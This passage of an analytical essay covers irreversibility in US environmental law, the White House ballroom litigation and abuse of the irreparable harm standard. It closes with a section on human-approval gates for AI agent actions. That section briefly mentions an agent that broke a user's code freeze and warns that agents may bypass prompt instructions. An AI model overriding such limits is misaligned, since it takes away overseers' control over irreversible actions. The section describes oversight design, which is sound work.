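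In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the government had leased land for drilling in a roadless area of national forest in Idaho and Wyoming without preparing an environmental impact statement. Some leases had a "no surface occupancy" clause, which kept the company off the surface unless the government later agreed. Under the others, the government could put reasonable conditions on drilling but could no longer refuse it. The Sierra Club challenged only the leases without the clause, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that issuing them without an impact statement was unlawful, because issuing them committed the government to allowing drilling. The government could either prepare the statement before issuing the leases or keep the right to refuse drilling until it had prepared one.

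The Ninth Circuit made the same distinction in *Conner v. Burford* (1988), which concerned more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. The government argued that it couldn't describe the effects of drilling before anyone knew where the wells would be. The court ruled that the government still had to estimate those effects before giving up the power to prevent them.

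Neither type of lease physically changes the forest when an official signs it, but only one lets the government say no later. That lease preserves the option value in the earlier forest example, because the official can still wait for the study. Since the government can lose the right to refuse at signing, the commitment point can come years before any physical damage.

The government could reverse even the unrestricted leases by buying them back, but it would have to pay for something it had previously been free to refuse. An official with no budget for that will probably let the drilling go ahead. In 1987 the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, thought drilling was too speculative at the leasing stage to require an impact statement. But in 2009, in a dispute over desert grassland in New Mexico, it treated leases without the clause as a commitment.

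A right to refuse can also be hard to use in practice. In a 1989 ruling about a proposed cargo port in Maine, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, described the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller" once it has started. Officials who have spent years planning a project don't read a late study with an open mind. The Ninth Circuit acted on a similar worry in 2000. Federal officials had promised in writing to support a whale hunt by the Makah Tribe before assessing its effects. Although no whale had died when they made the promise, the court held that they had committed themselves too early and made them start the review again.

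### Section 7(d) and the unfinished dam

Congress set a stricter deadline for endangered species reviews after a dispute over the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The dam was nearly complete, at a cost of more than $100 million, when the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that finishing it would unlawfully wipe out a small fish, the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year, and the builders finished it.

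Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act, which Congress added in 1978, applies while an agency consults wildlife officials about a project's effect on a protected species. During that time, neither the agency nor a company seeking its permission may make an "irreversible or irretrievable" commitment of resources if it would rule out a reasonable alternative that protects the species.

The last condition, that the commitment rules out alternatives, matters most. An agency that pays for a survey can't get the fee back, but it can still choose any site for its dam. If it pours the foundations at one site, it may rule out another that would have spared the fish. The Ninth Circuit held in 1994 that timber sales always count as such commitments and can't go ahead during consultation. In *Conner*, the court had already required wildlife officials to consider the whole project before it began,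 rather than study only the leasing stage and leave drilling for later.

This test also avoids the objection that time makes everything irreversible, because most steps leave the important choices open.

### Steps that each look harmless

An agency can get around a deadline for environmental review by dividing a project into parts. If ten timber sales each disturb 4% of a bear's range, an official may honestly find each one insignificant, though together they disturb 40%. Splitting a project can also affect a review's outcome by committing money early.

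Suppose a forest road would cost $3 million, the timber it opens up is worth $5 million after logging costs, and the logging would do $4 million of environmental damage. An agency that studies the road and the logging together should reject the project, because it loses $2 million. But suppose the agency studies the road first and leaves the damage from logging for a later review. The road looks worthwhile, because the $5 million of timber exceeds its $3 million cost. Once the road is built, that money is already spent, so the later review compares only the $5 million of timber with the $4 million of damage, and logging looks worthwhile too. The agency approves both steps, and the public ends up $2 million worse off.

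In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed the environmental effects of a logging road in Idaho but not those of the timber sales the road was for, even though it counted the timber as a benefit of the road. The Ninth Circuit required the agency to study the road and the sales together, because nobody would build the road without the sales, and the sales depended on the road.

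The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued national regulations in 1978 that had a similar rule. Agencies had to study connected actions in one statement and could not split a project into small parts to avoid finding a significant effect. While a study was under way, they generally could not take steps that would limit the choice of alternatives. Courts often ask whether each part has "independent utility", meaning that someone would build it even without the others. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington applied these ideas to four upgrades of one gas pipeline, which regulators had reviewed separately even though the upgrades overlapped in time and depended on each other.

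A project can have independent utility and still limit later choices. A new highway between two towns may be useful on its own but end at the edge of a marsh, leaving no sensible route for an extension except through the marsh. Federal highway rules therefore also require that a section not restrict the alternatives for later roads.

### What survived 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations effective April 2025, so each agency now follows its own procedures. The rules against splitting and against limiting alternatives during a study no longer apply nationwide as regulations. The duty to report irreversible and irretrievable commitments survived because it is in the statute itself. Section 7(d) and the lease decisions also still stand.

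Courts have become less willing to enforce NEPA, however. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the agency's impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference, and that an agency need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. A flaw in the statement is also not enough to cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

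The deadline from *Peterson* and *Conner* probably still holds, because *Seven County* was about how much an agency must study, not when. The rule against splitting a project is more open to challenge, because an agency can now describe the next step as a separate project and ask the judge to defer to that description. A plaintiff would have the strongest case with facts like those in *Thomas*, where one agency planned both steps and neither made sense without the other.

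### The White House ballroom

In 2025 the Trump administration began replacing the East Wing of the White House with a 90,000-square-foot ballroom. In the lawsuit that followed, judges decided at successive dates whether there was still something to protect. Their rulings don't settle when NEPA requires a study, because the case was mainly about whether a president may replace the wing without Congress's approval.

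The National Park Service did review the ballroom project first. In August 2025 it found that the ballroom would permanently harm the historic landscape, but that the impact was not "significant" because the agency would keep photographs of the East Wing and store selected materials from it. According to the later appeal ruling, *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (Millett and Garcia, 2026), the Park Service published neither finding. Photographs can't restore a building, and an unpublished study gives outsiders no chance to object before work starts.

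Crews began demolition in October. Millett and Garcia write that the whole demolition took place within three days, but the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) dates its completion to December. The table shows what people could still undo at each stage.

| Date | State of the site | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | East Wing standing | The whole plan |
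| December 17, 2025 | East Wing gone, underground work under way | The ballroom's size and design, if the government's assurances were right. The East Wing could return only as a copy |
| February 26, 2026 | Excavation and foundation work continuing | The same choices, probably at a higher cost |
| March 31, 2026 | Above-ground structure not due to start until April | The ballroom, probably without tearing down anything visible |
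| August 7, 2026 | Ground floor and parts of the supporting pillars begun | The structure, but only by demolishing it |
| August 31, 2026 | Construction free to continue | The same, with more to demolish each week |

The National Trust for Historic Preservation, which Congress chartered to protect historic places, sued on December 12. Roll Call (2026) reports that the Trust's complaint included a NEPA claim. The Trust asked for a temporary restraining order, and the government's lawyers answered that above-ground work would not start before April. They also told the trial judge, Richard Leon, that nothing suggested "anything irreversible" would happen underground.

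Leon refused the order on December 17 because he saw no sufficiently imminent risk of irreparable harm to the view. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s East Wing Construction Plans Can Continue, Judge Rules*, he also said that a missed procedure is not irreparable harm by itself. That fits the Supreme Court's decision about engineered alfalfa. He warned that if underground work determined the ballroom's size, the government should be prepared to take it down.

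The refusal was reasonable given what Leon had been told, but it relied on a promise that gets harder to keep as the work goes on. Millett and Garcia recall an earlier case in which the builders of electricity towers avoided an injunction by arguing that they could remove the towers if they lost. Once the towers were up, the builders opposed removal as wasteful and disruptive.

On February 26 Leon refused a preliminary injunction for a reason unrelated to harm. The Trust had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal agencies, and the office running the project was probably not an agency. The Trust had not yet claimed that the office was acting without any legal authority. Excavation and foundation work continued while the Trust rewrote its complaint (ENR, 2026), even though nobody had found that the harm could be repaired later.

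Leon granted the injunction on March 31, after the Trust added the missing claim. He found that Congress had probably not authorised the ballroom. In April he clarified that underground work could continue as long as it did not "lock in" the size and scale of the building above. Much like section 7(d), that condition lets spending continue but protects a choice the court may still need.

In January the government had told Leon that the bunker and the ballroom were independent, but in April it called them inseparable and argued that his exception for security work therefore covered the whole building. Leon found that these positions directly conflicted. Neomi Rao, who dissented on appeal, saw no contradiction, because a ballroom can help to protect a bunker while parts of its design remain open to change. That is possible, but Leon had refused to act in December partly because he thought the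 two could be separated. If a developer may call a project divisible to oppose an early order and then indivisible to oppose a later one, it can avoid ever facing an order at the right time.

The appeals court upheld the injunction by two votes to one on August 7. Judges Millett and Garcia found irreparable harm to Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian and Trust member who regularly walks past the White House. They relied heavily on the Park Service's own finding that the change would be permanent. They also noted that the government had not offered to remove the ballroom if it lost the case, and that it now insisted security required the building to stay. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that a court could not properly have stopped the project "even on day one".

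The judges disagreed most sharply about the harm on the government's side. The Secret Service said that the open construction site made the president harder to protect. Millett and Garcia replied that the government had chosen to create the site, and that the ballroom would not be finished until about summer 2028 anyway. Rao answered that a court must start from present conditions, and that a pause would prolong the danger. She seems right that it would, since a six-month pause probably means six more months of open site. But in Posner's formula, a defendant who keeps building raises *Hd*, the harm that a wrongful order would do, without becoming any more likely to win. Judges who count all of that harm reward whoever builds fastest, but ignoring it may leave people in danger because of someone else's decision. The Trust's lawyers accused the White House of trying to "outrun the courts",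 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The injunction never took effect. Leon had delayed his orders to allow an appeal, the appeals court suspended the injunction from April 17, and its August ruling gave the government two more weeks to go to the Supreme Court. Chief Justice Roberts suspended the injunction again on August 21, the day it was due to start.

On August 31 the Supreme Court extended that suspension by five votes to four. The majority thought the Trust probably lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have a concrete injury of its own, because Hoagland's distaste for the new building did not qualify. The majority also found that the government would probably suffer irreparable harm, partly because the trial judge had probably exceeded his authority and partly because senior officials had sworn that delay would endanger security. It weighed this harm against the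 offence to one member of the Trust, and said it was not deciding whether the ballroom was legal.

Roberts, dissenting with three other justices, thought it was probably illegal. He pointed out that the Court had accepted a wish to look at a crocodile as a legitimate interest for standing, and he saw no good reason to treat a wish to look at the White House differently. Both sides could accept that the building would change permanently, but they disagreed about whether the change injured anyone who could ask a court to stop it.

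The standing ruling may matter more for environmental review than anything the judges said about harm, because people who sue over a missing study often base their standing on their enjoyment of a place. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) sides with Roberts and calls standing in such cases "impossible" after the ruling. That seems too strong, because the majority kept an earlier decision in favour of people who had stopped fishing and swimming in a polluted river. Plaintiffs who use a place may therefore still be able to sue, though standing is harder to establish for those who only look at it.

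The suspension lasts until the Supreme Court has dealt with the government's planned appeal. On the day of the ruling, ABC7 New York's *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom* (2026) reported that key portions could be complete within months.

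## How vague is the irreparable harm standard, and how has it been abused?

In the White House ballroom case, two courts found irreparable harm to opposite sides within a month of each other. Both findings could be right, but pairs like this add to an old suspicion that judges define irreparable harm to fit the ruling they want.

### A vague term or a misused one?

In the 1978 article that gave Posner his formula, John Leubsdorf complained of a "dizzying diversity of formulations, unaccompanied by any explanation for choosing one instead of another". Griffin (2010), in *Litigating the Contours of Constitutionality*, quotes the remark and reports that Leubsdorf blamed the lack of any coherent theory of what preliminary relief is for. Three decades later the federal appeals courts still disagreed about how to combine the factors, and one scholar counted three tests within the Ninth Circuit.

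Most of that diversity is in how judges combine irreparable harm with the other factors, so it could persist even if every judge agreed on what the term meant. The term is also vague at the edges. Nobody can say exactly how hard a loss of customers must be to value before it counts as irreparable, even with more facts about the customers. But judges can also use a fairly clear term inconsistently, and that problem needs a different solution. Boudreaux thinks this happened after *eBay*. He argues that "irreparable" means "cannot be repaired", but some judges have started using it to mean "significant".

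Boudreaux chose a dozen environmental rulings as examples, so they can show that the confusion exists but not how common it is. He mainly contrasts two cases. In 2010, a federal appeals court accepted that Maine's trapping rules led to the illegal capture of Canada lynx, a protected species, but refused a permanent injunction because trapped lynx usually recover. In 2019, a trial judge in Washington barred a kind of net fishing because regulators had not properly consulted about North Atlantic right whales, and held that the potential harm to the whales was irreparable. Boudreaux infers that each court based its decision on whether it thought the animal was important.

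The two rulings seem easier to reconcile than that, because a lynx can recover from its injury, unlike a whale that drowns in a net. Boudreaux's better objection to the lynx ruling is that the law is supposed to remedy an injury to the people who sued, and their injury doesn't heal when the lynx does.

Other cases on his list support him more strongly. In a 2021 dispute over toxic chemicals on people's land, the judges thought irreparable harm was harder to establish because the state already had a cleanup plan. The same year, a court in Washington found no irreparable harm from an oil pipeline, largely because a big spill was unlikely. A Montana judge decided what was irreparable by looking at the purpose of the statute. These courts were considering other remedies, probability and legislative intent under the label of irreparable harm.

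Boudreaux concludes that the result depends entirely on the judge's discretion and policy views. A dozen selected cases can't establish that, but his explanation is persuasive. After *eBay* separated irreparable injury from the inadequacy of money damages, the test didn't specify which remedy must be unable to repair an injury for it to count as irreparable, so judges supplied their own answers.

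Boudreaux would drop the irreparable harm requirement for permanent injunctions. A judge who found a continuing violation of a statute would order it to stop unless another remedy was guaranteed to make the plaintiff whole, or unless the violation served a long-term "compelling national interest" and could not easily be fixed. He admits that the last exception is open-ended, so his test would move some of the vagueness there.

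Laycock thought judges could nearly always find irreparable harm if they wanted to. But the worst abuses arose where someone could obtain or escape an order without proving any particular harm, and they had little to do with borderline cases.

### Strikes

From the 1880s, American employers facing a strike often asked a judge to forbid it. The employer's lawyer filed a sworn complaint, often in stock wording, that the strikers threatened irreparable damage to the business, and the judge could issue a restraining order without hearing from the union. Felix Frankfurter and Nathan Greene described the practice in *The Labor Injunction* (1930) and counted 118 reported federal cases between 1901 and 1928. In 70 of them, the judge had restrained the workers without notice. A hearing came later, but strikes depend on momentum, and a union that had to stop picketing for a few weeks had often lost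 by then.

The orders could also ban much more than violence. During a railway boycott in 1894, a federal court in Chicago forbade the union's leaders to persuade railway workers to stop work. Eugene Debs, the union's president, went to jail for six months for disobeying, and the Supreme Court refused to free him.

Employers had a serious argument that strikes threatened irreparable harm. Some strikes were violent, the local police sometimes sympathised with the strikers, and few strikers could have paid for a wrecked factory. Harm that nobody will pay for can be irreparable, as it can be for the customer of a failing company. But these were questions of fact in each strike, and judges were accepting the employer's word on them.

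Congress responded in 1932 with the Norris–LaGuardia Act. Before a federal judge can issue an injunction in a labour dispute, the Act requires findings that

- the defendants have threatened or committed unlawful acts, and will commit or continue them unless restrained;
- substantial and irreparable injury to the employer's property will follow;
- for each item of relief, refusing it would injure the employer more than granting it would injure the defendants;
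- the employer has no adequate remedy at law; and
- the officers responsible for protecting the property are unable or unwilling to do so.

The judge has to hear witnesses in open court, where the other side can cross-examine them. An order without notice requires sworn testimony and lasts at most five days, compared with 14 under the ordinary federal rule. The employer must first make every reasonable effort to settle the dispute, and must post security that covers the defendants' legal costs.

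The Act kept the phrase "irreparable injury" but also required judges to answer narrower questions. The last required finding targets employers most directly, because it makes them prove their best argument, that the police won't help. It is hard to say how much the findings achieved by themselves, since the same Act prohibited injunctions against peacefully stopping work or publicising a dispute, which removed much of federal judges' power over strikes regardless of what they found.

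### Agreeing to it in advance

Many contracts state that any breach will cause irreparable harm and entitle the other side to an injunction. Such clauses are common in confidentiality agreements, company mergers and promises not to work for a competitor. The parties are trying to settle whether harm is irreparable before any has occurred, but the answer can depend on who can pay, what is for sale and how much time is left, which nobody knows at signing. In an employment contract, the employer usually writes the clause and the employee signs what is offered.

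The case for enforcing these clauses is strongest between two large companies with their own lawyers. They know their businesses better than a judge does, and each may have given up something to get the clause. If a company agrees that money won't repair a leak of its secrets, and benefits from that agreement, it has little ground to argue after leaking the other side's secrets that money would be enough.

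American courts disagree about how much weight to give a contract clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm. In *Smith, Bucklin & Associates v. Sonntag* (1996), a company relied on such a clause in a former employee's contract, and the federal appeals court in Washington called it an "insufficient prop". *Dominion Video Satellite v. EchoStar* (2004) concerned a broadcaster's exclusive right to show Christian programmes on a satellite service. The Tenth Circuit reversed a preliminary injunction in that case, holding that the clause was not enough on its own. The Second Circuit has given such clauses some weight, treating them as something like an admission by the person who signed.

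Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, goes furthest in deferring to contracts that say a breach would cause irreparable harm. Its supreme court held in *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012) that such a clause is enough to establish irreparable harm. One company had used another's confidential information in a hostile takeover bid, and the court upheld an order that delayed the bid for four months. But in *AM General v. Renco*, later the same year, a Delaware trial judge said he did not have to ignore the facts if they plainly showed no irreparable harm.

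A contract clause stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm moves the burden to the party that signed it, who has to show that the harm is reparable. The clause is a much weaker reason for enforcement against an employee who could not change the wording, and the Delaware rule on such clauses makes no obvious allowance for that.

### Patents and trademarks

Courts used to presume irreparable harm when a patent or trademark owner had a strong case on infringement, so the owner did not have to show separately that money would be inadequate compensation. Chief Justice Roberts defended patent injunctions in *eBay*, and trademark owners can add two arguments to his. A stranger who uses their name controls their reputation until the case is decided, and a customer who buys a bad copy may never return, leaving no record of the loss.

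A presumption of irreparable harm suits the typical patent owner but gives an unusual one more protection than its harm justifies. The licensing firm Justice Kennedy described wanted only fees, but it would have received the same presumption as a manufacturer losing its market.

The Federal Circuit said in *Robert Bosch v. Pylon* (2011) that *eBay* had ended the presumption of irreparable harm in patent cases. Bosch still won an injunction, because it had evidence of lost market share and there was reason to doubt that Pylon could pay a judgment. Patent holders could therefore still get injunctions without the presumption, at least when they had evidence of harm.

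The change was harder on trademark owners. *Herb Reed Enterprises v. Florida Entertainment Management* (2013) was about who could perform as The Platters, a 1950s vocal group. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the plaintiff would probably win but vacated the injunction because the trial judge's findings on harm rested on "platitudes rather than evidence". The plaintiff could point to an email from a customer who had wanted Herb Reed's band and been offered another, but the judges said this showed confusion rather than irreparable harm.

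Congress restored the presumption of irreparable harm for trademarks in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, but let defendants rebut it. In the first appellate decision on the new rule, *Nichino America v. Valent USA* (2022), Nichino, which sold a pesticide called Centaur, sued Valent over the name of its pesticide, Senstar. The Third Circuit held that a defendant only has to produce some evidence that irreparable harm is unlikely. The plaintiff then has to prove the harm without the presumption, as before. Valent offered evidence that farmers choose pesticides carefully, and the court ruled against Nichino.

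A presumption of this kind does limited damage because it only decides which side must address harm first, and a defendant with no answer on harm probably deserves to lose that issue. The Act created no similar presumption for patents. Judges can also create one without Congress, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit seemed willing to allow this for computer-access cases.

### Harm to the government

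When a judge issues an injunction blocking a government policy, the government often asks a higher court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the applicant must show that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay. The court also considers the harm to other people and the public interest. The recurring dispute is whether a government must identify any injury beyond the injunction itself.

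The idea that a state is irreparably harmed whenever a court blocks one of its laws began as a remark in 1977, when William Rehnquist, acting alone, allowed California to keep enforcing a law about new car dealerships. Yaradi, in *The Regrettable Rebirth of “Irreparable Harm to the Government”* (2026), recounts that Rehnquist first gave practical reasons, such as the difficulty of closing dealerships that opened in the meantime. He then added that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from enforcing a statute enacted by the people's representatives. The remark attracted little attention until Chief Justice Roberts, also acting alone, repeated it in *Maryland v. King* (2012), when he let Maryland keep collecting DNA from people charged with serious crimes.

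There is a respectable argument that a state suffers irreparable harm when a court blocks its statute. Courts presume that statutes are constitutional, and if a court blocks a valid one for two years, nobody can compensate the voters for that time. The harm resembles that of a march blocked until its date has passed. But Shapiro points out in *Whose irreparable harm?* (2025) that Roberts did not rely on this argument alone and also described a concrete and continuing harm to Maryland's police work.

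The Supreme Court took the claim much further in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025). President Trump had issued an executive order restricting birthright citizenship, and several judges had blocked it nationwide. The Court held that federal judges generally have no authority to block a policy for people who are not parties to the lawsuit. It found the harm irreparable because the judges' orders improperly intruded on another branch of government and kept it from enforcing its policy against those people. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that on this view "the President is harmed, irreparably, whenever he cannot do something he wants to do".

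Shapiro notes that the Court took the language about intrusion from a 1993 opinion by Justice O'Connor. She had also found that the injunction in that case imposed a heavy administrative burden, because officials had to find and process whole classes of immigration applications. The citizenship injunctions only required officials to carry on as before.

Yaradi argues that the Court has since stretched both precedents. It now applies *King*'s language about statutes, which a legislature debates and passes, to executive orders, which one person signs. It also cites *CASA*, which concerned injunctions that protect everybody, against narrower injunctions. It did both in *Trump v. Orr* (2025), a case about a rule that passports must show the holder's sex at birth, where the injunction protected only a defined class of passport holders. The majority found irreparable harm because the government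 could not enforce a policy with foreign-affairs implications. It did not discuss the harm to the passport holders, although the trial judge had found that they faced harassment, violence and severe distress.

Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, also complains that *CASA* has been read too broadly, mostly by the administration. She reads it as a decision about how widely an order may reach, based on a 1789 statute, and says it left judges other ways to protect large groups. She filed a brief in the case, so she isn't a neutral observer, but a ruling about excessive orders seems a poor basis for presuming harm from orders that are not excessive.

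One of Yaradi's examples is weaker. In a dispute over cancelled research grants, Justice Kavanaugh sided with the government partly because the researchers had not promised to return the money if they lost. Yaradi calls this shifting the burden of proof. It may be, but losing money that nobody will pay back is also a conventional kind of irreparable harm. The tobacco companies in Canada made the same argument against a government.

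A court that wants to defer to legislatures can do so more openly. Griffin describes a 2008 decision in which the Eighth Circuit required plaintiffs challenging a state statute to show that they were likely to win, while other plaintiffs needed only a "fair chance". Griffin thinks this requirement undervalues constitutional rights, but it is easier to see and argue about than an assumed injury.

### What the counts show

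Yaradi reports that the second Trump administration had filed 32 emergency applications at the Supreme Court by March 31, 2026. In 2025 the Court decided 25 disputes over the administration's actions through emergency applications and ruled against it in five, giving the administration a success rate of 80%. The Biden administration filed 17 applications in four years and won 53% of them.

Other counts differ in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026) cites one commentator who found 30 applications between January 20 and November 6, 2025. The Court had granted 24 of them and had not yet decided two. He counted 19 under Biden and eight in the sixteen years of Bush and Obama combined.

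Defenders of the Court's record say the administration picks which cases to bring to it. Jonathan Adler, a law professor whom Yaradi quotes, thinks this is the main reason for the administration's success. Executive Functions' *The Supreme Court Is Not Cowering Before Trump on the Shadow Docket* made the argument early, when there had been only six orders. It counted two wins for the government, one loss, two split decisions and one non-decision, and noted that the administration had not sought emergency relief from other defeats, such as the injunctions protecting law firms. Yaradi's figures fit this explanation, since 233 lawsuits against the administration's actions were active at the end of March 2026, many times the number of emergency applications.

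Adler also defends treating delay as a harm, because a president has only a few years to carry out what voters chose, and opponents can win by delaying a policy until the term ends. Kavanaugh argued in *CASA* that a major new policy often needs one answer for the whole country, usually from the Supreme Court, on whether it applies while the case goes on.

Selection probably explains much of the success rate, so the rate is poor evidence of abuse. But selection doesn't explain an opinion like *Orr*, where the complaint is about the reasoning. Adler's point about time is a good one, but it applies to both sides, because a passport holder who wins in three years will not get those years back either.

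If judges presume irreparable harm to the government, and some also presume it for anyone who alleges a constitutional violation, the two presumptions cancel out. Posner's formula depends on the size of each harm, but a presumption establishes only that the harm exists, so the judge is left to decide by guessing who will win the case. Kavanaugh has defended deciding by the likely winner when both sides face weighty harms, but this is harder to defend when nobody has checked whether the harms are weighty.

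### The *Margolin* order

An association of immigration judges challenged a policy restricting what its members could say in public, and an appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge to look into whether the usual complaints system for federal employees still worked. The government asked the Supreme Court for a stay to halt that while it appealed. On December 19, 2025, in *Margolin v. Nat. Assn. of Immigration Judges*, the Court refused. "At this stage," it wrote, the government "has not demonstrated that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay". The government could apply again if the trial judge ordered discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence.

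No justice noted a dissent. Baude (2025), in *Margolin and Irreparable Harm*, thought the refusal notable because the Court had seemed close to treating harm to the government as automatic, but he warned against reading much into so short an order. The government was complaining about an inquiry that had not begun, so the justices may have meant only that the harm was not imminent.

In May 2026 the Court ruled for the government and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With Trump in Immigration Judges Venue Fight* (2026), criticised the appeals court for going beyond the claims in front of it. So the government had a winning case in December, but the Court still refused a stay because the government could wait. If the test had become only a prediction about the merits, the Court would have granted the stay.

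The D.C. Circuit soon reasoned similarly in *Miot v. Trump* (2026). The administration had ended the protected status that allowed about 353,000 Haitians to live and work in the United States, a judge had postponed the change, and the government asked for a stay of the judge's order. Two of the three appeals judges refused. The government had named no injury except the intrusion on the executive. It had also declined to seek a stay of an earlier order that kept the same status in place for months because, it said, the status would expire soon anyway. The judges asked why a delay the government had tolerated then would now cause irreparable harm, as a judge would ask a trademark owner who had waited three years to sue.

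Judge Walker dissented, reading *CASA* and *King* to mean that an improper intrusion is irreparable harm, and accused his colleagues of following the *CASA* dissenters. He accepted that the harm would weigh less if the government were likely to lose, but he thought the government would win because the statute barred judges from reviewing such decisions. The Supreme Court then took the case and, as the National Constitution Center reports, decided it in full instead of ruling on the stay. It agreed with Walker that the statute barred most of the challenge.

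The Court's later rulings leave it unclear how much of the irreparable harm requirement the government can meet by arguing that the judge was wrong. In June 2026 the Court refused by five votes to four to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her case continued. According to the extract in Congressional Digest's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the majority refused because the government had not shown it was likely to win. Only Justice Jackson's separate opinion, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) summarises it, relied on the government's failure to show irreparable harm. In a later dispute about the midterm elections, the Supreme Court (2026) repeated that the government must show that such harm is likely. Then, in the ballroom case, the majority said the trial judge had probably exceeded judicial authority and counted that as part of the harm.

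### Who applies the label

In each of these disputes, someone could use a phrase in place of evidence and had an interest in doing so. The employer swore to irreparable damage in stock wording, and the party that expected to sue wrote the contract clause. Patent owners and governments relied on presumptions that judges had made in their favor. That is less suspicious, because a judge gains nothing from the outcome. But once judges make a presumption for good reasons in one kind of case, anyone who can describe a different case in the same words can use it. In this way, the presumption in *King*, which concerned a DNA statute, came to be used for a passport rule.

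Clearer definitions would have done little to prevent this abuse. Everyone knew roughly what the employers meant by irreparable damage, and a better definition would have changed only the stock wording. Congress was more effective in 1932, when it asked about facts that the other side could contest, such as whether the police were able to protect the factory. The same approach worked on a smaller scale in *Miot*, where the judges compared the government's claim with its actions a few months earlier.

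Critics of these shortcuts sometimes forget that proving harm through witnesses takes time, and a secret can get out before the hearing starts. A presumption is reasonable when the harm nearly always follows and the other side has a real chance to show that this time it won't. The strikers had no such chance, because the strike was usually over by the time a judge heard them.

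## How are agent actions sorted by reversibility today?

Unlike a judge, the designer of an approval gate has to sort kinds of tool call before anyone knows which file or customer a particular call will affect. Companies and governments mostly give designers examples of actions that should wait for human approval. Three research teams have built more systematic methods, and one has defined exactly what it means to undo an action.

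### What companies tell developers and agents

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, recommends pausing for approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). It also recommends a pause before sensitive actions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

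In OpenAI's example, a developer sets the tool that cancels customers' orders to require approval. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the software holds the call and saves the agent's state. Someone approves or rejects the request, possibly much later, and the agent continues from where it stopped. No similar mechanism enforced Lemkin's code freeze.

The guide doesn't use the word "irreversible", and developers have to decide for themselves which actions are "sensitive". Its examples are of limited help because they include both edits and order cancellations, and an edit is usually easier to undo. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI more specifically tells developers to block some actions outright, including destructive changes and the removal of data, and to send ambiguous or high-risk actions to a person. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the software should refuse the action.

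Anthropic appears to rely more directly on reversibility. *Executing actions with care*, an unofficial copy of instructions for Claude Code, directs the agent to consider the "reversibility and blast radius" of its actions, meaning whether someone can undo them and how much else they could damage. The agent can freely edit local files and run tests, but it should check with the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse, affects shared systems, or is otherwise risky or destructive.

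The copied passage gives examples of the harm to avoid, such as lost work and unintended messages, but it does not define "hard to reverse", so the agent has to judge that for itself. The passage also describes pausing to confirm as little trouble, which is no longer true when an agent pauses hundreds of times in an afternoon.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a general pattern in which software sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The paper counts five levels in Claude Code's permission settings, from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories will block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

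### What governments ask for

The first paragraph of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. A later paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that these people be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state.

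The article does not define irreversible actions or include a general rule that a person must approve them first. Its wording suits a system that advises someone. If the system ranks job applicants, for example, a manager can ignore the ranking. But an agent's output may be an email it has already sent, and by then the power to reverse the output and the stop button are useless. Whoever oversees such an agent has to be able to override it before it acts, which designers are left to work out for themselves.

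Singapore's guidance deals with agents directly. A minister announced it in January 2026, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls it the world's first governance framework designed for them. The version from May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA advises organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, which can cover

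- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median; and
- anything else the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA gives examples of irreversible actions but no definition. In its discussion of risk assessment, it treats reversibility as a matter of degree and asks whether someone can easily reverse a change. For instance, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day but can't take back an email it sent to outsiders. This approach can conflict with the list of examples, which includes payments even though a company may easily get back a mistaken payment to a regular supplier.

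In a case study on a popular open-source agent, IMDA also recommends enforcing approval through software where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. That risk is the main weakness of the instructions to Claude Code if nothing else enforces them.

Another of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a Singapore software company with an agent that handles internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

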